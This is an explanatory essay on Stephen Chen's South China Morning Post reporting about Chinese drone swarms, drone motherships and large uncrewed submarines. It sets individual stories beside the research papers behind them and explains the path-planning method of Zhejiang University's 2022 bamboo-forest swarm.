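# Stephen Chen's reporting on Chinese drone swarms and autonomous uncrewed systems

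## Who is Stephen Chen, and how are these stories made?

Stephen Chen is the science news editor of the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, where he has worked since 2006. According to the SCMP, he has produced many exclusives on Chinese research, "some highly controversial or shrouded in secrecy". Much of this work is about weapons, and he has often written about drone swarms, aircraft that would carry and release drones, and very large robot submarines.

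The South China Morning Post (SCMP) dates from 1903. The Chinese technology company Alibaba owns it, as an opinion article in the paper noted in March 2026. Foreign media and think tanks rely on the SCMP for news of China, so a claim in one of its science stories can spread widely before anyone looks at the research behind it.

Reports about drones use a few terms loosely, so it helps to define them. A *drone swarm* is a group of drones that coordinate with one another instead of each having its own pilot. A *drone mothership* is a larger aircraft or vessel that carries smaller drones and releases them near their task. Both are *uncrewed systems*, meaning any aircraft, ship, submarine or vehicle with nobody on board, whether a person steers it remotely or it steers itself.

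The word "autonomous" causes most of the confusion, because a headline about an "autonomous swarm" could refer to either of two abilities. *Navigation autonomy* is a machine's ability to find its own way and avoid collisions without human steering. *Targeting autonomy* is its ability to select a target and use force on it without a human decision. A machine can have one without the other. The drones that Zhejiang University flew through a bamboo forest in 2022 found their own way between the stems but attacked nothing. A gun fixed to a ship's deck that fires by itself at incoming missiles has targeting autonomy, even though it doesn't navigate. A weapon with targeting autonomy that can kill is a *lethal autonomous weapon*, although states disagree on the exact definition.

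A reported weapon's *stage of evidence*, or how far it has been developed, also matters. The stages are concept, simulation, laboratory or wind-tunnel test, flight or sea test, and service with troops. Many designs never get past simulation.

### From a journal paper to a headline

Chen often bases a story on a single paper in a Chinese-language journal. His story of 14 September 2025, for example, covered a study of submarine hunting with AI, published that August in *Electronics Optics & Control*. Meng Hao, a senior engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, had led the study. Chen named the journal, the engineer and the institute, and reported the study's suggestion that submarines might soon find it nearly impossible to survive a naval conflict. According to the headline, AI could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. The headline attributed this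 claim to "Chinese defence scientists", though some headlines of this kind include no such attribution.

Then comes a comparison with something American or allied. Chen measured a new Chinese military data link against Nato's. Writing about a planned cargo ship for 14,000 containers, he compared its thorium reactor with the one in the US Navy's Seawolf attack submarines. Chinese engineers tested a cobalt-mining vehicle on a seamount in the western Pacific, and the headline ran "China crosses US second island chain", after the string of American bases that lies on the way. These comparisons give a foreign reader some sense of scale. They also turn a mining trial into a move in a military contest, whatever the engineers had in mind. (Editors commonly write a newspaper's headlines, so a byline does not settle who chose the words at the top.)

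In April 2026, SCMP's feed of Chen's stories listed 50, published between 27 July 2025 and 5 April 2026. Chen signed 47 alone and three with colleagues. Eight of the 50 headlines mention drones. Eleven mention the United States, North America, Nato, Nasa or Elon Musk's satellite network Starlink, and four of those eleven are drone stories. The rest of the list includes stories on hypersonic missiles, microwave weapons, gold deposits and a railway in Laos, and an obituary of the physicist Chen-ning Yang.

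Four of the 50 stories describe their source as peer-reviewed, meaning that other specialists read it before publication. They cover a drone that fires a rifle, a missile that changes shape in flight, a launcher for clearing space debris, and Meng's submarine study. The true number is probably higher, since the feed carries only the opening sentences of each story. Other openings cite a paper without mentioning peer review, or credit "scientists involved in the project". Peer review is also weaker evidence than a lay reader may suppose, because reviewers can judge whether a method makes sense but do not normally see the weapon tested.

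Checking these stories against the papers takes some work. Most of the papers are in the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a subscription database that requires searching in Chinese, and SCMP does not link to them. Many have an English title and abstract, so the first check is often easy once a reader has the file.

### The Pekingnology review

The most detailed criticism of the genre is *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post*, a 2025 essay in Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs. It compares nine SCMP science stories, dated between April 2024 and March 2025, with the Chinese papers behind them, which it shares with readers. The essay argues that SCMP presents early designs as finished systems on the strength of one paper that nobody has questioned. It also argues that the stories mostly leave out outside experts, dwell on military uses and current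 conflicts, and credit "China" with what may be the work of a few academics. According to the essay, most readers don't notice these problems because the stories don't link to the papers.

The review deliberately names no reporter and says only that a tiny group had the bylines on most of the stories. It is therefore evidence about a genre at SCMP rather than a verdict on Chen. None of its nine stories falls within the feed's dates.

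Some of the gaps Pekingnology found are large. In April 2024 SCMP reported that Chinese scientists had increased the radar signature of the F-22, an American stealth fighter, 60,000 times. Pekingnology counted 21 mentions of the F-22 in the story and none in the paper. The researchers had written an algorithm to allocate beams and power among several radars, and had tested it in 100 simulated runs of 240 seconds each, using reflection data from a scale model. The reviewer could not find the figure of 60,000 in the paper. It appears to come from dividing two numbers in SCMP's story, which gave the F-22's apparent size on radar as 1 square centimetre and said the new method would make such a jet look like an ordinary fighter of 6 square metres. If so, the figure is based partly on public estimates of the F-22 rather than on the paper.

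A September 2024 story described Starlink signals exposing a stealth target to Chinese radar. The team did run a field experiment, flying a small commercial drone back and forth across the line between a satellite and a receiver. But the paper was about detecting small, low, slow drones. Its abstract gives a maximum horizontal detection distance of 77.2 metres, in simulation, for a drone at an altitude of 100 metres, which is far from showing that the method could find an F-22.

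In another case, SCMP wrote that researchers had installed a cheap Nvidia computer module in a hypersonic aircraft. The researchers had actually run a model of an engine on an embedded controller. They cautioned that using it on a real vehicle would take further research, which SCMP reported in the seventeenth paragraph.

The reviewer considers the story about a quantum-computer attack on encryption one of the milder cases, faulting it mainly for its excited tone. The accusation that SCMP consults nobody is also a little too broad. In the Nvidia story, SCMP reported that the company had declined to comment, and in a story about an ocean whirlpool, it reported that the scientists had refused to discuss a possible link to an American submarine accident. Still, asking a company or an author for comment is different from asking an independent radar engineer whether the claim is plausible.

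### The cable cutter

The story that provoked the review appeared in March 2025 under the headline "China unveils a powerful deep-sea cable cutter that could reset the world order". SCMP described a compact device that could cut armoured undersea cables at depths of up to 4,000 metres, and called it the first such tool that any country had officially disclosed. The source was a 24 February 2025 paper in the journal *Mechanical Engineer* by a team led by the engineer Hu Haolong, from the China Ship Scientific Research Centre and an affiliated laboratory.

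Hu's team designed an electric cutter with a diamond-coated grinding wheel. In a laboratory test, they mounted it on an underwater manipulator arm in a water tank and cut through armoured cable 60 millimetres thick. *China’s Deep-Sea Cable Cutter*, published in India's World, also described the trials as ground trials.

Testing in a tank shows that the wheel cuts cable, but not that the motor, seals and housing survive at 4,000 metres, where the pressure exceeds 400 atmospheres and a robot arm has to work in near darkness. SCMP described those conditions, and the titanium shell and oil-compensated seals meant to cope with them, but did not make clear that the team had tried the device only in a tank, so a reader could easily think it had already been to the seabed.

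"Unveils" and "officially disclosed" are also hard to defend, because the Chinese government announced nothing. Some engineers published a paper in a journal that promises authors a decision within five working days and charges them a fee. The paper was in a subscription database for about a month before SCMP wrote about it. Pekingnology cites the five-day promise as a reason to doubt the journal's peer review, which is fair, and adds anonymous complaints from a review website, which are much weaker evidence. Its author also mistakenly mocks a 450-millilitre "fuel tank". The cutter is electric, and the Chinese text gives 0.45 litres as the volume of oil inside the device. Oil-filled housings are a common way to balance deep-sea pressure.

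Bloomberg still relayed the story, and gCaptain's *China Discloses Powerful Deep-Sea Cable Cutter, SCMP Reports* carried the Bloomberg version to a shipping audience, with "discloses" in the headline and a reference to the peer-reviewed paper. *Cutting through narrative*, a commentary from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, objected that the headline did not fully match the technical realities of undersea cables. Yet a Lowy scholar quoted by Pekingnology read the "very public unveiling" as a sign that Beijing was sending a message, although the publicity came from SCMP.

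SCMP reported that the tool's makers intended it for civilian salvage and seabed mining, then discussed what might happen in a crisis at Guam, a cable hub and American military base. A tool that cuts cables for salvage can also be used for sabotage, so the concern has some basis. But the newspaper inferred that risk, and its story gave no evidence that the engineers or anyone else planned such a use.

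### The Baidu correction

A year earlier, a story produced by the same method had sharply reduced a company's market value, at least for a day. On Friday 12 January 2024, SCMP reported that a laboratory of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Chinese military, "has forged a physical link" between its own AI system and Ernie, the chatbot of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Baidu denied any partnership the next day. On Monday its Hong Kong shares fell more than 11.5 per cent, according to The Week's *Tech firm Baidu denies report that its Ernie AI chatbot is linked* (2024). The drop reduced the company's value by about HK$36 billion.

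SCMP first changed the wording without explanation to say only that the laboratory had "tested" its system on Ernie, as OODA Loop's *Baidu sinks most since 2022 despite denying links to PLA AI* recorded. It then added a notice acknowledging the change, with the sentence "There is no dedicated line between the two." Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* puts the notice at 6:04 pm on the Monday, after the market had closed. The newsletter's later review dates it to Tuesday, but the earlier account is more precise and was written that week.

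By Pekingnology's reading, the PLA researchers typed questions into two public chatbots and copied out the answers. They gave Ernie two prompts about an American air attack on Libya, and gave Spark, from the company iFlyTek, one prompt with a map from the 1991 Gulf War. In their paper, they proposed a design for a military AI that would help commanders understand a battlefield, but did not show that such a system existed. They called the work a preliminary idea and attempt.

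The correction left most of this unchanged. The amended South China Morning Post story, *China’s military lab AI connects to commercial large language models*, still describes a military AI that feeds battlefield data to chatbots with no human involvement. It also dates the Libyan scenario to 2011, whereas Pekingnology traced the prompt to the American operations of 1986. The story does say that the work was preliminary, and it quotes an outsider, an unnamed computer scientist in Beijing. But the scientist's warning that the Terminator films "may really come true" gives readers little help in judging the paper.

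### The case for the reporting

These stories are still useful. Without SCMP, hardly any English reader would hear of these papers. Chinese military institutes disclose little about their work, so what their engineers publish is among the better clues to it. Even a simulation of a system that is never built can be informative. Chen reported in September 2025, for example, that naval researchers were studying how to stop a thousand drones from overwhelming a warship, which shows at least what some of them fear.

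SCMP's stories also usually give the lead author, institute, journal and date that a sceptic needs to check the claims. Pekingnology could critique nine of the stories in detail because the newspaper had identified its sources. But the reviewer spent hours on the F-22 story and had to learn some radar theory. Few readers will do that, and an editor could make checking easier by printing the paper's title and stating plainly what the researchers tested.

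Some of Chen's signed stories state their caveats clearly. An August 2025 story on a new jamming technique opens by describing the work as still at an early stage, with its feasibility verified by computer. Another calls a microwave weapon a blueprint and its power theoretical. The headline of a third describes China fielding a prototype of a global missile-defence system "before the US can come up with a plan", but the story's second sentence says the platform is in its early stages of development. The habit that Pekingnology described therefore appears under Chen's name, most visibly in headlines, but the text beneath is often more careful.

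SCMP is not alone in mining Chinese documents. A report in the Taipei Times (2025) on the PLA's use of AI drew on two years of patents, tenders and research papers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University in Washington, analyses 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, won by 1,560 organisations. A contract notice is stronger evidence than a journal paper because it shows that the military agreed to buy something. A pattern across thousands of notices is also less vulnerable to a few bad documents than a story based on one paper.

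Seeking comment also lets readers weigh a claim against the rebuttal. When the Taipei Times (2024) reported that Chinese military researchers had adapted one of the American company Meta's open AI models, it included a named Meta executive's statement that any such use was unauthorised and the company's argument that a single outdated model hardly mattered. Baidu's denial, by contrast, came a day after SCMP's story.

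## What did the bamboo-forest swarm do?

Zhejiang University's 2022 drone flight is far easier to check than most of the research behind SCMP's weapons stories. The team described it in English in *Swarm of Micro Flying Robots in the Wild*, published in *Science Robotics* on 4 May 2022, and posted its measurements in a public *Dataset* (2021). The paper's first author, doctoral student Xin Zhou, lists the software and the earlier programs it was developed from on a personal web page.

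In the best-known part of the experiment, ten drones took off in a bamboo forest in Zhejiang province and wove between branches and bushes over uneven ground. Each was palm-sized and weighed about 300 grams, as Yu reported in *Swarm Robots Buzzing into Reality* (2022). The drones had no satellite positioning, map of the forest or central computer directing them. Each carried a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing the views from two lenses, a tilt sensor, and a small onboard computer that did the planning.

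### Four tests

The forest flight was one of four tests. In the others, the drones flew through dense crossing traffic, kept a formation that they regained after passing obstacles, and followed a person. The person-following test used four drones and the other tests used ten, according to Xu, Gao and Zhou in *A Gentle Introduction to "Swarm of Micro Flying Robots in the Wild"*. Ohio State University's *Watch a Swarm of Drones Autonomously Track a Human*, a summary of a story in the American technology publication The Verge, describes a group of ten and says the swarm can also track a walking human, so a reader would naturally assume that all ten drones followed the person.

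TechLife's *The Robot Swarm In Science Fiction Was Developed By Zhejiang University* reports that no drone collided in the traffic test, even though the experimenters turned off the satellite signal, added obstacles and deliberately got in the drones' way. The article appears to be a machine translation of a Chinese news article that cites the university. TechLife doesn't give the number of attempts, which makes the absence of collisions less meaningful. It also reports that the load on the onboard processors stayed below 40 per cent in all but a few situations, which would leave them capacity for other work.

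The team's earlier flights give an idea of the pace. In *EGO-Swarm*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2020) flew three drones out of a forest with trees about 2 metres apart, limiting them to 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk. In *Decentralized Spatial-Temporal Trajectory Planning for Multicopter Swarms*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) flew three drones at up to 2 metres per second through an indoor obstacle course whose narrowest gap was less than a metre wide.

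Enrica Soria, a roboticist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Lausanne who took no part in the research, told the news agency AFP that no drone swarm had previously flown outdoors in an unstructured environment. In the AFP story, carried by ScienceAlert, she said earlier swarms had flown either in open space or with the positions of obstacles programmed in. But the laboratory behind the 2022 flight had already flown three drones through unmapped woodland in 2020, so the 2022 flight was a first only if three drones are too few to count as a swarm.

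### How a drone plans its path

In *Swarms of flying robots in unknown environments*, a commentary for the same journal, Soria (2022) credited the planning algorithm. In each cycle of the algorithm, a drone estimates its position from camera images and tilt readings, maps the obstacles in view, computes a path for the next few seconds, and steers along it. The computation takes a few milliseconds, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientists develop trajectory planning system for collision-free flight of drone swarms* (2022).

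The path is a chain of short curves. The waypoints *q*, where one curve meets the next, and the durations *T* of the curves determine its course. In *Geometrically Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Multicopters*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved that for any given waypoints and durations, exactly one path takes the least control effort, which roughly means it is the smoothest. A desktop computer can construct this path directly, without searching for it, in about a millionth of a second per curve. The planner therefore only has to adjust the waypoints and durations, which changes the path's shape and timing together. The team named this method MINCO, for "minimum control".

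To decide between possible paths, the drone minimises a cost. Zhou and colleagues wrote it out in their 2021 report:

$$\min_{q,\,T}\;\; \lambda_e J_e+\lambda_t J_t+\lambda_d J_d+\lambda_o J_o+\lambda_w J_w+\lambda_u J_u$$

Each *J* is something to keep small, and each λ is the weight that the engineers give it:

- $J_e$ is control effort, or how sharply the drone has to change its motion, added up over the flight.
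- $J_t$ is the total flight time.
- $J_d$ penalises exceeding the drone's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).
- $J_o$ penalises passing too close to an obstacle.
- $J_w$ penalises passing too close to another drone.
- $J_u$ penalises uneven spacing between the points at which the computer checks the path. If those points bunch up, a thin obstacle can slip between them, which matters a good deal among bamboo.

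Zhou's web page describes the 2022 software as EGO-Swarm with MINCO added, so its cost function is probably close to this one, though some terms and weights may differ.

The penalties for obstacles, other drones and physical limits all work the same way. At each check point, the computer measures how far the path breaks a rule, a quantity called *G*. The penalty is zero if the path keeps the rule and otherwise grows with the cube of *G*, so a large breach is penalised far more heavily than a slight one. For two drones, $G = C^2 - d^2$, where *C* is the clearance they should keep and *d* is the distance between them at the same moment. Two paths may cross as long as the drones reach the crossing at different times. The formula also gives vertical distance less weight than horizontal distance, so a drone must leave extra room above or below a neighbour, where rotor downwash is a hazard.

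When a draft path runs into a stem, the planner finds a clear way round, then records a point on the stem's surface and the direction from there towards safety. It measures the path's distance from the stem as how far the path lies from that point in that direction, which is faster than computing a full map of distances. EGO-Swarm can also reverse the direction, work out a path round the other side, and fly whichever path scored better.

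### Two drones at one gap

Suppose drones A and B both have to pass through a gap wide enough for only one. A has already broadcast a path through the gap at 1 metre per second (all numbers here are illustrative). B's draft path follows the same line at the same speed, 0.2 seconds behind. The drones would be 0.2 metres apart, but they should stay 0.8 metres apart.

B can change its own path but not A's. Suppose they share the line for one second, the collision penalty has a weight of 100, and each second of delay adds 1 to B's total penalty. If B arrives δ seconds after A, its total penalty, ignoring the small effort of slowing down, is $100\,(0.8^2-\delta^2)^3+\delta$ for delays of up to 0.8 seconds and δ for longer ones.

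| B's delay behind A | Distance between them | Collision penalty | Time cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.2 m | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.8 |
| 0.4 s | 0.4 m | 11.1 | 0.4 | 11.5 |
| 0.77 s | 0.77 m | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 s | 0.8 m | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 s | 1.2 m | 0 | 1.2 | 1.20 |

The optimal delay is about 0.77 seconds. If B starts 2 metres from the gap, it slows to an average of 0.78 metres per second on the approach and goes through behind A. It also comes 3 centimetres inside the clearance, because the time saved outweighs the tiny penalty. Such a penalty discourages near misses but doesn't forbid them, so engineers need heavy weights and a generous clearance, and the computer has to check the finished path.

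A planner that could change a drone's path but not its timing would have to send B on a detour to delay it by half a second, and the detour might block a drone coming up behind. EGO-Swarm had this weakness because the type of curve it used made timing hard to adjust. Zhou and colleagues compared it with the 2021 planner in a simulation with eight drones and 100 obstacles. The average flight took 16.9 seconds with the 2021 planner and 19.6 with EGO-Swarm, and the 2021 planner's paths were much smoother. Its drones also flew closer together, with a smallest separation of 1.22 times the distance at which two drones would touch, against 1.57 times with EGO-Swarm.

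### Sharing plans by radio

After planning a new path, a drone broadcasts it to the others, which treat that drone as a moving obstacle when they plan their own paths. The drones do not negotiate with or command one another. In EGO-Swarm, the message was smaller than half a kilobyte. It describes the whole path, so a receiver can calculate where the sender should be at any moment in the next few seconds, which it could not do from the sender's current position alone.

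Because messages can arrive late or get lost, Zhou and colleagues had each EGO-Swarm drone repeat its broadcasts. Each drone also checks every incoming path for a conflict as soon as it arrives, which gives two drones a chance to replan if they plan at almost the same moment, before either has received the other's path. Drones ignore paths too far away to matter, which limits the computation needed as the swarm grows.

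In the 2021 design, each drone built its own map, and the radio network carried only planned paths and signals to synchronise the drones' clocks. Ohio State University's summary instead says the drones pool their camera data, so that one drone can plot a route from what its neighbours have mapped.

Sharing planned paths works only if the drones' position estimates are consistent with one another. Without satellite navigation, small errors in each drone's estimate add up, and in EGO-Swarm the mismatch between drones could grow to half a metre. So when one drone had another in view, its computer compared the neighbour's observed position with the one predicted by the neighbour's broadcast path, and corrected for the difference. It then erased the neighbour from the camera image so that the map would not show an obstacle where a drone had passed.

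### Rescue and pursuit

The researchers present the work as civilian. Zhou suggests searching for missing people in woods too dense for rescuers to walk through easily, where small drones can fly through narrow gaps and a group can cover more ground before its batteries run out. Xu and colleagues also mention animal and plant research, and Fei Gao, one of the team's leaders, predicted that aerial robots would deliver parcels to balconies within five years. Soria expected practical use in a few years, but only after tests in places such as cities, where drones constantly encounter people and vehicles.

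Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London, who studies the use of drones in combat, saw clear military potential in the swarm. Schwarz told The Verge, in comments that appear in Fanatical Futurist's *Watch as these playful autonomous drones chase down a human* (2023), that armed forces want drones that can navigate cluttered places, for urban warfare among other purposes. Schwarz was particularly worried about the drones' ability to follow a human, because it overlaps with projects to build lethal drones that would spare soldiers the risk of fighting in cities.

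The planner is also easy to adapt, since a new task can require only an extra term in the cost function. *Distributed Swarm Trajectory Optimization for Formation Flight in Dense Environments*, a related paper from 2021, adds a term that measures how far the swarm has strayed from the desired formation. A military engineer could start from the same published code.

The experiment demonstrated autonomous navigation. The planner works out how to reach a goal but does not choose it. Following a person is closer to what a weapon would have to do, but identifying an enemy among other people and deciding to use force are separate problems. The team tested neither, and the drones carried no weapons.

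The drones did not face an opponent either. They flew without satellite positioning, which would be an advantage wherever an enemy jams it, but they still depended on radio to learn one another's plans. The team designed for an unreliable network, which is a milder problem than deliberate jamming. The swarms were also small, with ten drones in the air in 2022 and 40 in the large simulation of 2021.

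Some coverage focused on the risks. OECD's *Chinese Scientists Develop Autonomous Drone Swarm Capable of Human Tracking* (2022) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. The entry, whose summary is AI-generated, raises possible misuse in surveillance or war but acknowledges that no harm had occurred. The OECD cautions against reporting the monitor's contents as its official view.

### Faster drones and larger swarms

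Later research has far surpassed the 2022 flight in some respects, though often by giving up something else. The biggest gain is in speed. The University of Hong Kong's *HKU engineering team revolutionises drone technology with bird-like autonomous flight* (2025) describes SUPER, a drone that flies among obstacles at more than 20 metres per second and avoids wires as thin as 2.5 millimetres. It detects obstacles up to 70 metres away using lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its computer always prepares two paths, a fast one into unexplored space and a safe one that stays within space it has already found to be clear. But SUPER is a single drone, and at 1.5 kilograms it weighs about five times as much as each Zhejiang drone.

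Swarm size has grown mainly in simulation. In 2025 roboticists simulated up to 1,000 robots in real time with a planner that takes less than a millisecond to pick each path from a precomputed library. Such a test provides little evidence of how a thousand real drones would behave when sharing the same radio channels.

*An autonomous drone swarm for detecting and tracking anomalies among dense vegetation* addresses finding people, which is a different problem from flying between trees. Six commercial drones searched dense forest for people by their body heat, after a seventh had led them to the area. This is close to the rescue work that Zhou described, but these drones relied on networked satellite positioning, which the Zhejiang team's drones did not use.

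Robot teams can also learn to coordinate from examples instead of optimising a mathematical objective written by engineers. *EgoSwarm* (2026), a different system from the Zhejiang team's EGO-Swarm, trains robots partly on demonstrations by groups of people. Its tests involve passing objects, carrying them together and handling large flexible materials, so the results are evidence about learned teamwork rather than flight through a forest.

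### Whose story was it?

News of the bamboo flight spread mainly through AFP, whose story ran on ScienceAlert, in Malaysia's The Star as *Drone swarms can now navigate themselves through thick forest* (2022), and elsewhere. The next day, 6 May, the South China Morning Post posted a short video, *Autonomous drones fly through Chinese bamboo forest* (2022). Its caption names no reporter, attributes the claim that the flight was a first to the researchers, and does not mention weapons or the United States.

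No known article about the experiment carries Chen's byline. The video is SCMP coverage, but there is no known reason to credit it to Chen.

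## What do the swarm and mothership stories claim, and what supports them?

The fullest swarm story under Chen's own byline, *Chinese scientists create swarming drones that can rapidly multiply mid-air* (March 2024), describes a drone that can split into two, three or even six smaller drones over the target area. Chen called it "a new type of war drone unlike any ever seen on the battlefield". Before it splits, it looks like an ordinary multirotor, the kind of drone with several small propellers that hobbyists fly. Each smaller drone has only one blade but can hover, and each could have its own job, such as reconnaissance, command or attack. Shi Zhiwei's team at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics designed the drone, and Chen's source was the team's peer-reviewed paper.

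### The drone that splits

The maple seed inspired the design. Its single off-centre wing makes it spin as it falls, which slows its descent. A monocopter is a powered aircraft that uses this principle, spinning its whole body to stay in the air. By 2012 the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin had developed one, the Samarai, but it carried too little energy and payload to fly for long. Shi's solution was to have small drones travel joined together and separate on arrival.

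Earlier attempts to join drones had made them less efficient. According to Chen's story, which The Star reprinted in full, Shi's joined craft has nearly twice the flight efficiency of a multirotor of similar size. After they separate, the small drones are still over 40 per cent more efficient than ordinary ones.

A gain of this kind is plausible, because a large rotor needs less power than a small one to hold up the same weight. For an ideal rotor, the power needed to hover is

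$$P=\sqrt{\frac{W^3}{2\rho A}}$$

where *W* is the weight, *ρ* the density of the air and *A* the area that the blades sweep. Halving the power by this route alone takes four times the area. But Chen's story leaves "flight efficiency" undefined, and it is unclear whether "similar sized" refers to weight or width. That matters a good deal. Four propellers packed inside a circle can already sweep about 69 per cent of it, so one rotor filling the whole circle would be only about a fifth more efficient. The rest of a twofold gain would have to come from somewhere else, such as better blades or a lighter body.

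The team tested blades in a wind tunnel until it found a shape that worked whether the drones were joined or separate, and wrote new control software. In flight tests, both the joined craft and the single drones were stable, so the project is well past the simulation stage. Chen did not report how many flights or mid-air separations the team completed, or the drone's range or payload.

Chen wrote that air defence crews assign weapons according to the number of drones on their radar, so a sudden jump in that number when the joined craft splits could overwhelm the defences and shock their operators. For example, a crew that sends two interceptors at every drone would send two at the joined craft, then need twelve when it split into six. But this works only if the craft survives until it splits, because one hit before then can destroy all six drones. Chen acknowledged that the joined craft was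 slower than some high-performance military drones, which would give the defenders more time.

The scene of stunned radar crews was probably a small part of *Combinable samara aircraft and controlled separation technique* (Tong, Shi and colleagues, 2024), if it was there at all. A samara is a winged seed, and the paper appeared under the journal's special topic of new aerodynamic layouts. None of the 31 works it cites is about air defence, and most concern the flight of single-blade or joined aircraft. Chen quoted only one sentence from it, a mild claim that the technology may "further enhance the effectiveness of drone use". He dated the paper to February 2024, but the journal's record gives 1 December 2023 for publication and 25 March 2024 for the online version.

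Mid-air separation was not new either. The Nanjing team cites a 2019 paper from Singapore on joined samara wings that separate as they descend. *Cooperative Modular Single Actuator Monocopters Capable of Controlled Passive Separation* (Cai, Win and colleagues, 2022) then demonstrated separation with powered drones. Magnets held two units together, and changing the rotation speed changed the centrifugal force pulling them apart, so the craft needed no extra motor to separate. The researchers flew the units singly, joined and separating, while a motion-capture system tracked them. *SplitFlyer Air*, by Bai and Chirarattananon, describes a four-propeller drone from Hong Kong that splits into two flying halves. Chen did mention that Western teams had built similar machines. The Nanjing craft seems to be new in its efficiency, and perhaps in its number of units.

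Other outlets changed some details when they retold the story. Business Insider reported that the drones were faster than traditional multirotors, although Chen had written only that they flew faster joined than alone. Kyiv Post, citing Business Insider, repeated the mistake. DroneDJ's *China reveals drone capable of dividing into several effective UAVs* applied the "nearly double" figure to the separated drones instead of the joined craft. EurAsian Times' *‘Tactical Shock For Adversary’* followed Chen's text closely but added the subheading "A Gamechanger, Say Chinese Researchers", although no researcher in the article uses the word "gamechanger".

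Asia Times went furthest, imagining the drones packed into a missile's warhead as "intelligent bomblets" that would find and destroy targets by themselves. It made clear that the drones would first have to be turned into weapons. The US Department of Defense had already asked for proposals for a similar weapon, a missile that would release attack quadcopters, in January 2017. But Chen had reported no test of autonomous targeting, so the most alarming feature of this version came from Asia Times's retelling.

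Business Insider asked outsiders about the splitting drone, in an article that survives as a repost, Newscontroller's *China is reportedly developing military drones that can split into 6* (2024). Will Shumate, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, agreed that a threat that suddenly multiplied could overwhelm a defence. Shumate thought the drone could be a tactical game changer if it were ready for a war that day, but did not expect China to field it soon. TP Huang, a computer scientist who follows China, considered the drone minor compared with the country's more than 2,000 drone companies, which could overwhelm a defence through sheer numbers. Huang's point is hard to answer, because a military that can afford to launch six cheap drones has less need of one that splits into six.

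### The carrier at five times the speed of sound

Most of Chen's other swarm stories are about getting drones to a distant target. His *Can China’s hypersonic drone carrier bring Nasa’s ‘scissor wing’ dream to life?* (17 August 2025) described a proposed uncrewed mothership that would fly at five times the speed of sound and release up to 18 combat drones behind enemy lines.

The design has one long wing mounted on a central pivot. At low speed the wing sits straight across the fuselage and produces 9.1 times as much lift as drag. Near the speed of sound it turns to 45 degrees, one side forward and the other back, which weakens the shock waves but cuts the lift-to-drag ratio to 5.6. At Mach 5 it lies along the top of the aircraft, and the body provides the lift.

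RNA Media's *Drone Swarm Attack* (2025), an Indian account of the same story, traces the design to a peer-reviewed paper by Professor Ma Yiyuan of Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. The carrier would carry 2,000 kilograms, fly at an altitude of 30 kilometres, and return home and land itself. In simulations of flight near the speed of sound, shock waves moving along the wing shifted the centre of lift and pushed the nose down, which could lead to an uncontrollable dive. The simulations more likely concern the new aircraft than the AD-1, the NASA aircraft that inspired the design, because the AD-1 never flew anywhere near the speed of sound. RNA Media, however, presents the problem as a fault of the AD-1.

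The AD-1 therefore offers limited support. NASA flew it 79 times between 1979 and 1982 but turned its wing no further than 60 degrees, where the aircraft handled poorly. Those flights don't show how a wing would perform at 90 degrees and Mach 5. Releasing the drones would also be difficult, because they would have to withstand the heat and shock waves around the carrier. Eighteen drones sharing 2,000 kilograms equally could weigh about 111 kilograms each. The carrier could slow down before releasing them, but it would lose the speed that protects it.

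Chen's headline was a question and the text called the design "proposed", both fair for a concept at the simulation stage. Within nine days, DroneXL's *Hypersonic Drone Carrier* (2025) had dropped most of that caution and presented a university team's aerodynamic study as a national weapons project. It announced that China had "unveiled plans to leapfrog U.S. military technology" and said Chinese engineers were overcoming the old control and heating problems with AI-driven design and smart materials.

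Other signed stories involve real aircraft but overstate what they can do. *China unveils first high-speed VTOL jet drone* describes a jet from Beihang University that takes off and lands vertically, and includes a photograph of it starting its engine before a test flight. According to the headline, it "makes every warship an aircraft carrier". A ship with a jet drone on its deck gains a useful scout or weapon, but an aircraft carrier operates dozens of aircraft and has the fuel, workshops and crew to keep them flying. *Smooth test flight proves ‘new concept’ human-drone design for China’s next-gen fighter* describes a stealth fighter combined with two drones that can break away from it. The line under the headline calls it "the latest weapon in China's arsenal", but a photo caption on the same page says it is still under development.

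### Refuelling on the way to America

Chen's story of 19 December 2025 ran under the headline "Landmark in-air refuelling test extends China's drone swarm delivery range to US homeland", but its opening describes a test in which Northwestern Polytechnical University flew only two uncrewed aircraft, a receiver and a tanker with a refuelling pod. During high-speed formation flight, the receiver located, tracked and docked with the tanker without human steering. Citing scientists involved in the project, Chen wrote that this "could be" China's first openly reported flight test of its kind.

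Docking without a pilot is a serious achievement in autonomous navigation, because the receiver has to match the tanker's speed almost exactly and meet a small moving target in disturbed air. But the test involved two aircraft, not a swarm, and the distance in the headline is an extrapolation. Los Angeles is more than 10,000 kilometres from Shanghai. To deliver a swarm there, China would need a mothership that could carry it, tankers far out over the Pacific with enough fuel to get home, and a way to get all of them past American defences. The test is relevant only to the refuelling, and the opening paragraphs give no sign that China has a plan for such a mission.

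The headline of 5 April 2026, by contrast, played down a threat: "China not targeting US West Coast with ultra-large underwater drones: lead scientist". Chen's story started from physical evidence. China's military parade in September 2025 included two robot submarines, the HSU001 and the AJX002, each nearly 20 metres long. Western media had also found one more than 40 metres long in satellite images of a naval installation. Chen described these as the largest uncrewed submersibles in the world.

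A hull of that size has room for a lot of fuel and cargo, but a parade and a satellite photograph don't show how far the submarine can travel, what it carries or how well it navigates. The scientist's denial is weak evidence too. An engineer can explain what a vessel is for, but naval commanders decide where to send it, and no Chinese scientist would be free to announce that California was a target. The denial is still worth reporting because American concern about the submarines was based largely on their size.

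In September 2025 Chen also reported a proposal by naval researchers to protect warships from drone swarms with layers of satellites, AI-powered sensors, hypersonic missiles, lasers and microwave weapons. Some experts likened the plan, which existed only on paper, to a digital Great Wall.

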